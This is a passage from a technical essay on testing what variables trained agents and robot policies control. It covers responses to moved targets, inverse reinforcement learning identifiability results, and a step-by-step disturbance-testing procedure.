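At the start, about a tenth of the disturbance remains, which is the margin Powers asks for. After 48 actions, over nine tenths remains, and the planned grasp hardly depends on where the roller is. ImageWAM's gain fell similarly, from 0.885 to 0.063.

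Park and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which all begin with the arms in roughly the same pose, paired with many target positions. Later in a demonstration, the pose is specific to the target the arms are approaching. An arm halfway to the left while the target is on the right is therefore in an off-path state, and the policy tends to continue to the left. The arm's pose acts as a kind of memory, even in a policy that has no memory. The researchers didn't investigate the mechanism inside the network.

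This test gave the model only one real image after the roller had moved. If the model needed more images to plan the rest of the movement, it used its own predictions, so the test doesn't show how it would respond to a steady supply of new ones. A second experiment provided that supply while the target kept moving, but new images alone did not restore the response. FastWAM grasped the roller in 10% of 300 trials when it received a new image every 24 actions, and in 13% when it received one every 8.

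*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) measured how the timing of a change affects ten policies, using three matched runs. The first run continued undisturbed. In the second, the change was in place when the robot began the instruction. In the third, the same change came while the arm was moving, usually when the gripper was within 6 cm of the object. The policies completed the disturbed instruction 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points less often than in the undisturbed run. These averages understate the effect of a change because they include cases where the change could not take place.

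Changes to what the robot sees, such as a shifted camera, lowered performance by 5.4 points less when they came during the movement, probably because the arm had already made progress. The advantage disappeared when the researcher returned the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction. For physical changes, such as moving the target, timing had no detectable effect. Performance was an estimated 0.6 points worse when these changes came during the movement, with an interval from 2.2 points worse to 0.9 points better.

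This seems to conflict with the collapse that Park and colleagues found. Pakdamansavoji moved targets by only 6 or 12 cm, and the estimate also covers obstacles, pushes on the arm and dropped blocks. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues also found that moving two bottles by at most 7 cm after 24 actions, before either gripper had touched a bottle, reduced success from 100% to 67% with FastWAM and 73% with ImageWAM. Another difference is that Pakdamansavoji's policies kept receiving real images after the change. The policies also differ, and no experiment has run both tests on the same one.

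### Blocks of actions

Many policies also respond late because they don't take a new observation at every step. As *μVLA* (2026) explains, vision-language-action models typically predict a block of future actions from one observation and execute the whole block, open loop, before taking another. At ten actions per second, a block of 24 actions lasts 2.4 seconds, during which an object moving at 20 cm per second travels 48 cm.

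*Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) compares policies that execute blocks of actions with versions that look before every action. The policies with blocks did significantly worse when the goal zones moved during the task. When random forces disturbed the robot, a policy with blocks did worst on average, although all the policies succeeded nearly every time without these forces.

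Another remedy is to let the policy revise the remaining actions in a block as new information arrives. The system in *ActionCodec2* (2026) can receive the objects' measured positions after each action. When the objects moved randomly, it grasped the target in 46.2% of episodes, compared with 27.6% for a version that received information only at the start of each block. Both versions were trained further with reinforcement learning, so these policies did learn partly from reward.

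Executing actions in blocks doesn't explain why some arms return to a learned place, however. In *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026), π0.5 received new images every five actions, and every image showed the objects in their swapped positions. It still succeeded in only 19.5% of 200 episodes, compared with 100% in the original layout. When only the target was moved, success fell more gradually, to 91% of episodes at 7 cm from its usual place along one axis, 59.5% at 14 cm, 39.5% at 21 cm and 10.5% at 28 cm.

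A fixed path would probably miss an object 7 cm from its learned place, so π0.5 seems to correct its movement near that place. The wrist camera may help. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three models using the wrist camera still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks.

### Changes that restored the response

Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes, which raised its average score on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5%. The gain was largest for moved cameras (55.6% to 92.8%) and smaller for changed object layouts (68.7% to 77.6%). When the arm started in a different pose, the score rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

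Singh and Kanjilal, of the start-up ragento.ai, placed the objects at random in nearly every training demonstration. They also gave their policy, RageVLA, an explicit list of the objects and their positions, which a separate network reads from the camera image. With swapped objects, RageVLA succeeded in 96.5% of episodes, compared with 19.5% for π0.5 in the same test. With the target moved by 28 cm, it succeeded in 86.5%. They trained the policy only once and did not test the randomized demonstrations and the object list separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

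They also gave each object in the list the position of another object and left the camera images unchanged. In the original layout, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was following the list rather than a memorized path. When they removed the list, success in the original layout didn't fall, so the policy could also find the target from its other inputs.

Responsiveness can also improve without any training. Zhang and colleagues used the two routes they had found in π0.5 to adjust its movements as it generated them. If *v* is the predicted movement, *v*_g the part due to the route through the image and *v*_d the part due to the direct route, their method uses

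*v* + *a* × *v*_g − *v*_d,

where *a* sets how much to strengthen the first route. On a group of LIBERO-PRO tasks with swapped objects, the share of runs that reached the target rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Performance on the original tasks stayed about the same.

For moving targets, Park and colleagues exploited the fact that their models respond well at the start of a movement:

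1. The model predicts the whole movement, which gives the time of the grasp. Meanwhile, the arm starts to move.
2. A separate tracker estimates the target's speed and predicts where the target will be at that time.
3. The system edits the starting image so that the target is in the predicted place while the arm is still in its starting pose. The model plans a grasp from this edited image.
4. The controller joins the plan to the arm's actual position, then refines it using new images.

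The table gives success rates in simulation, with 300 trials for the roller and 192 for the second task.

| Method | Grasp a moving roller | Move a moving object to a moving place |
|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, new image every 24 actions | 10.0% | 33.3% |
| FastWAM, new image every 8 actions | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| FastWAM, given true images of the near future | 27.0% | 49.0% |
| DynamicWAM, trained on moving objects | 52.0% | 53.1% |
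| FastWAM with the new planning method | 83.3% | 80.7% |

When the researchers planned from the arm's current pose instead of its starting pose, success with the roller fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which supports their explanation of the collapse. On a real robot that had to pick up a moving piggy bank, the method succeeded in 23 of 30 trials, while replanning every ten actions succeeded in none.

FastWAM therefore failed despite having the skill to grasp the roller in its new place. But the improved response belongs to the whole system, because the tracker, not FastWAM, senses the target's motion. The basic version estimates this motion once, near the start, so it would miss a later change in direction. The researchers added an extension for such cases.

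*AIRoA-0* (2026) describes a real robot that sorts colored parts into bins and adjusts when a person moves the bins, although its training data contained no such disturbances. While the arm was lowering a green part, a person pushed the bins aside so that the red bin was underneath. The arm moved across and dropped the part into the green bin. Later in the run, the person swapped the green and yellow bins, and the robot put the next green part into the green bin in its new position.

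The swap shows that the policy was not aiming for a learned location, at least in this run, and the move during the descent shows that it was not following a path fixed at the start. It behaved as if it were controlling the distance between the part and the green bin. This is a single demonstration with no success rate, and the bins moved only a short way along a row. Moving the green bin by larger distances at different points of the descent would show whether this policy's response also weakens as the arm gets closer.

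## How far disturbances can identify what an agent controls

The robot that dropped a part into the green bin, wherever a person pushed the bin, may have been controlling the distance between the part and the bin. It may also have been aiming for the largest green area on the table. Pushing the bins around a hundred more times would not show which, because the green bin would still be the largest green area. Placing a larger green cloth beside the bins would separate the two explanations, because the bin and the largest green area would then be in different places.

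A disturbance can rule out a candidate variable only if the agent would respond differently depending on which variable it controls. Mathematical work on inferring rewards from behavior has studied the same problem and shows how much ambiguity experiments can remove.

### Which ambiguities an experiment can remove

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a broader idea than a controlled variable, but the two are related. An agent that controls its distance from the cheese acts much as if only the cheese earned a reward.

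In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an agent that takes the shortest path to a square *x* from anywhere in a small maze. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, less than *x*, and pass through *y* whenever a shortest path to *x* allows it. Moving the walls can show which is true, whereas watching the agent longer in the same maze can't. In one new layout, the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8, as in their simulations, *y* must be worth at least about a fifth (0.8⁷) as much as *x*.

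Experimental unidentifiability is ambiguity that another experiment can remove. Representational unidentifiability remains after every experiment, because the rival descriptions predict the same behavior in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are the same values on a different scale.

A reward that is the same everywhere causes more trouble. An agent with such a reward has no reason to prefer any action, so everything it does is optimal and no experiment can rule the reward out. Amin and Singh therefore only require a method to find the right reward when the true one is not constant. The requirement doesn't cover an agent that replays a memorized path of eight moves. Such an agent has no preference about its situation, but a method that assumes it is pursuing something will find a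 reward for it anyway.

Their main result concerns an experimenter with complete control over the environment. It makes four assumptions:

- There are *d* states, and the reward depends only on the state.
- The agent behaves optimally in every environment that the experimenter chooses.
- The experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state, not just along one run.
- The experimenter can make any action lead from any state to any other, with any probability.

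The experimenter can then find the reward of every state to within ε, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, in O(log(*d*/ε)) experiments. This means that the number of experiments grows only in proportion to the logarithm of *d*/ε. The method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the partner state. Its choice shows which of the two it values more. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.
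2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. If the agent takes the gamble, the gamble is worth at least as much as the state. Adjusting the odds narrows down the state's value by half each time, again for all states at once.

With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 to measure the rest, or 21 in all.

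Few experimenters can let a mouse jump between arbitrary squares, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls, which were in place before the agent acted. In a 10 by 10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best result from a single maze had an error of more than 5 for at least one square. When the experimenter chose each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the error fell to 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with 0.97 for random mazes.

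### What a single environment leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much ambiguity remains when an experimenter knows an agent's policy perfectly but sees it in only one environment. Their agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, so it takes every action with some probability. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability of action *a* in state *s*, *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) the probability that this action leads to state *s*′, γ the discount factor and λ the weight of the bonus. The rewards that fit the policy are exactly those of the form

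*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all next states *s*′ and *v* can assign any number to each state. On the 9 by 9 grid with four moves, there are 81 × 4 = 324 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 81 × 3 = 243 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell add up to 1. That leaves 81 numbers that the experimenter can choose freely.

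Observing the agent with a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, removes all of this freedom except for an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough. Let *T*¹ₐ and *T*²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action *a* in the two environments, γ₁ and γ₂ the discount factors, and *I* the identity matrix. For every action, write the blocks *I* − γ₁*T*¹ₐ and *I* − γ₂*T*²ₐ side by side, then stack the results into one matrix, which has two columns for each state. The two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of independent columns, is one less than its total number of columns. For the 9 by 9 grid, the rank must be 161 out of 162.

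Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments is enough if some variable, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else. An agent may prefer sunny days, but if it can't affect the weather, that preference never shows in its behavior. Powers's test has the same limit, because an agent can't restore a variable that its actions don't affect. This limit matters little for predicting behavior, since such a preference doesn't change what the agent does.

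All these results assume that the agent chooses optimally in each new environment, which a trained network usually doesn't. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a lasting change, which a system can learn about over many episodes, from a change in one episode, which it can't adapt its policy to. A thermostat would keep operating as before if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, and most trained policies would also stay the same until someone retrained them. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy.

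Retraining the network in every new environment would mostly reveal the reward that its designers programmed, which they already know, and not a proxy, which is a property of the finished policy. The logarithmic bound is therefore best read as a limit on what well-chosen experiments can achieve with an ideal subject. If a less than ideal agent got stuck against a wall, an experimenter using this method would wrongly infer that it was trying to stay there.

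### Choosing the next environment

Work on reward inference is still useful for deciding what to change next. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives an example with three goals and several lava squares. In a fixed maze the agent always goes to the nearest goal, so its behavior never reveals the other two. The method keeps a range of plausible reward functions and looks for the maze where a policy based on current knowledge would fall furthest short of the best policy for the true reward. After three mazes chosen this way, it had located all three goals and most of the lava.

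*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses the environment that would add the most information about the least-known aspects of the reward. The method was tested on sets of 100 random mazes, each with three goals of different value. With 20 demonstrations, it predicted good behavior as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100 demonstrations.

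Their method often picked mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. There the simulated agent moved in all directions equally, which showed that no square within its reach was worth more than another. The earlier method tends to avoid such mazes, because no policy can do much worse than the best one in them. For a trained network, the earlier method is probably the safer choice, since a network that can't reach its goal may just get stuck.

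Villin and colleagues also prove a bound on how badly the inferred reward can perform in a new environment. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other part comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations don't shrink it. If the cheese is yellow in every maze, more demonstrations won't show whether the agent seeks cheese or yellow things. Inferences can also transfer between environments in only one direction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two gridworlds with the same features but different layouts. What a learner infers in the first holds in both, but what it infers in the second may fail in the first.

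In all of this work, the experimenter fixes the environment before each demonstration, so the theory doesn't cover agents that remember where the cheese was before it moved.

### Failure after a disturbance

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the question of how to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. The Amidar agent's collapse did not show whether the agent lacked the goal or the ability to achieve it. An experimenter can take several precautions against such an ambiguous result.

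The simplest precaution is to move the agent into a state it has met before. Putting the agent back at (2,5) on the 9 by 9 grid does this, because the agent crosses that cell in every run. If the policy has no memory, an unfamiliar view then can't explain a failure.

In relay evaluation, the states are recoverable but may be unfamiliar to the agent that takes over. Lan and colleagues plotted the states visited by six simulated humanoids and found almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. States from early in an agent's own training are a compromise, because they are varied but not entirely new to it.

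This precaution has a limit if the object stood at (9,5) in every training episode, because every state with the object somewhere else is then unfamiliar. Moving the object is the only way to tell whether the agent seeks the object or the place, but it is also the disturbance most likely to make the agent break down. A baseline like the invisible coin in CoinRun helps, and so does a little further training with the moved object.

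The experimenter should also vary the size of the disturbance. Suppose the heater in the thermostat example can deliver at most 6,000 watts, and the room loses 200 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside. The heater can then keep the room at most 30 degrees warmer than the outside. At −10°C outside, the room stays at 20°C, but at −20°C it falls to 10°C. The heater is still opposing the cold, since the room would have fallen to −5°C if the heater had stayed at 3,000 watts, but the drop to 10°C looks like a failure of control. A series of smaller disturbances would show where the heater reaches its limit.

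*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) disturbs four trained agents while they balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers added random noise, a lasting push or a short pulse, at different strengths, to the physics, the agents' actions or their observations. Short pulses in the observations had no significant effect on any agent, even at very high strengths. Pulses in the actions made one agent fail at lower strengths than the other three. Testing only one type and strength of disturbance could therefore have made the agents look equally robust or quite different, depending on the choice.

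Timing matters for the same reason. In the test with the simulated robot arms, an experimenter who moved the roller only after 48 actions would have concluded that the policy was aiming for a fixed place.

### Comparing the disturbed run with a fresh episode

A recurrent agent may also fail because it is following outdated information. To check this, the experimenter saves the environment's state immediately after the disturbance and runs the episode forward from there twice, with the same number of steps left each time. In one run the agent keeps its internal state, and in the other the experimenter resets it to its start-of-episode value. The difference between the two runs measures how much the agent's memory from before the disturbance helps or hurts.

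Resetting the memory may itself be harmful, so the experimenter also needs the same pair of runs without the disturbance. The success rates in this table are invented to show how to read the result.

| | Memory kept | Memory reset |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 95% | 80% |
| Cheese moved at step 20 | 60% | 75% |

Memory raises the success rate by 15 points without a disturbance and lowers it by 15 points after the cheese moves, a change of 30 points. The agent with a fresh memory loses only 5 points when the cheese moves, so it can evidently find the cheese in its new place. Most of the 35-point drop in the first column therefore comes from what the agent remembered. With 100 runs in each cell, the 30-point change has a standard error of about 8 points, so it would be hard to attribute to chance.

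For a memoryless policy, the two columns should agree except for chance. If they don't, the experimenter has probably failed to copy something, such as an enemy's speed or the earlier frames in the network's input. Saving the complete state is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot the experimenter can only rebuild the scene approximately, so the comparison needs more runs.

Resetting the agent's memory can also mislead, because a network with an empty memory in the middle of a maze may be in a situation that never arose in training. To avoid this, the experimenter can start an episode with the cheese already in its new place, let the agent walk to the same square, and compare its behavior from there with that of the disturbed agent. Both agents then have a memory of the episode, but only the disturbed agent remembers the cheese in its old place. The agent must reach that square in both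 versions of the maze, so the experimenter may have to guide it there.

### An agent that looks up every action

An agent that restores the variable after every disturbance might still be using a stored table with the right action for every state. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives the example of two programs that play tic-tac-toe, one that searches through the possible moves for the best one and one that looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program takes the new rules into account and still plays perfectly, while the other program keeps making moves aimed at three in a row.

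Tables of this kind are possible in small worlds. On the 9 by 9 grid, the agent can be in 81 cells and the object in 80 others, so 6,480 entries would be enough to seek the object from anywhere. In Sokoban, four boxes and four targets on an open 8 by 8 floor can be arranged in about 400 billion ways, if a box can start on a target. With 60 free squares for the player, that makes about 24 trillion states, before counting any walls. An agent trained for two billion steps could have met at most one in 12,000 of them. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues more generally that a table is practical only in fairly simple environments, and that a system using one can only interpolate crudely when it meets new inputs or goals.

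Crude interpolation may still be enough for some robots. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues, 2026) proposes that diffusion policies, which generate a robot's movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, essentially memorize a table of actions. The paper argues that this helps explain why these policies do well when trained on few demonstrations, and suggests that a simpler and faster table could replace them.

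One answer to the objection is that a complete table is a control system. Its action depends on the current state, so it works in closed loop, and the variable returns to its value after a disturbance. A simple thermostat is a table with two entries, one for a cold room and one for a warm room, so if a table can't control a variable, neither can the thermostat. The memorized path is different because it runs open loop. Comparing agent and device mixtures wouldn't rule out the table either, if the table makes the same moves as an agent with a goal.

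Restoring a variable in familiar states doesn't show general competence. Witty and colleagues define three levels of such competence by the states in which an agent does well, meaning that its reward is close to the best possible and it estimates that reward accurately.

| Level | States in which the agent does well |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Those it reaches with its own policy from a normal start |
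| Interpolation | Those that some other policy could reach from a normal start, but its own does not |
| Extrapolation | Those that no policy could reach from a normal start, although the game's rules still apply to them |

They illustrate the levels with a gridworld where every move takes the agent to the right, so no policy can reach the corners on the left. An agent that stores a separate value for each cell could visit every reachable cell during training and learn the best move there, so it would pass the tests of repetition and interpolation perfectly. It would have nothing useful stored for the corners, so only the extrapolation test would reveal that it hasn't generalized. Unreachable states also help an outside evaluator, who may not know which reachable states the agent visited in training but can be sure that it never visited these.

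On the 9 by 9 grid, moving the agent to (5,7) tests interpolation, because another policy could have walked there. Moving the object tests extrapolation if the object never moved in training. The agent's memory can change this classification. In a maze where the cheese starts in a random place, another episode could have produced the same positions of mouse and cheese. But the cheese never jumps in an ordinary episode, so moving it leaves a recurrent agent with a memory that training could not have produced.

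Both answers are correct, because "control" describes what happens to a variable and "general competence" describes how widely it happens. For predicting what the agent will do, the range of conditions in which it restores the variable matters more than whether it uses a lookup table. If an agent restores the variable after all of 60 randomly chosen disturbances, we can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 5% of cases of the same kind. This bound doesn't cover larger disturbances, new layouts or changed rules. Failing under changed rules doesn't show that an agent uses a lookup table, because most trained networks receive no description of the rules and may fail too.

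### The resulting procedure

1. List the variables that fit the agent's undisturbed runs, along with a fixed direction and a memorized path.
2. Find a change for which the rivals predict different behavior. Start with changes that leave the agent in familiar states, and say whether each change comes before or during the episode.
3. Check that the task is still possible after the change, and find out whether the agent can learn it with a little more training.
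4. Make the change at several sizes and times, and record where the agent goes as well as what it earns. Compare the effect on each variable with the effect you would expect without opposition.
5. Run the agent from the same state with its memory reset, and repeat both runs without the disturbance.
6. Hide the remaining variable from the agent and check that it stops restoring it.
7. Repeat the test in states that training could not reach, and limit the conclusion to the range of states tested.
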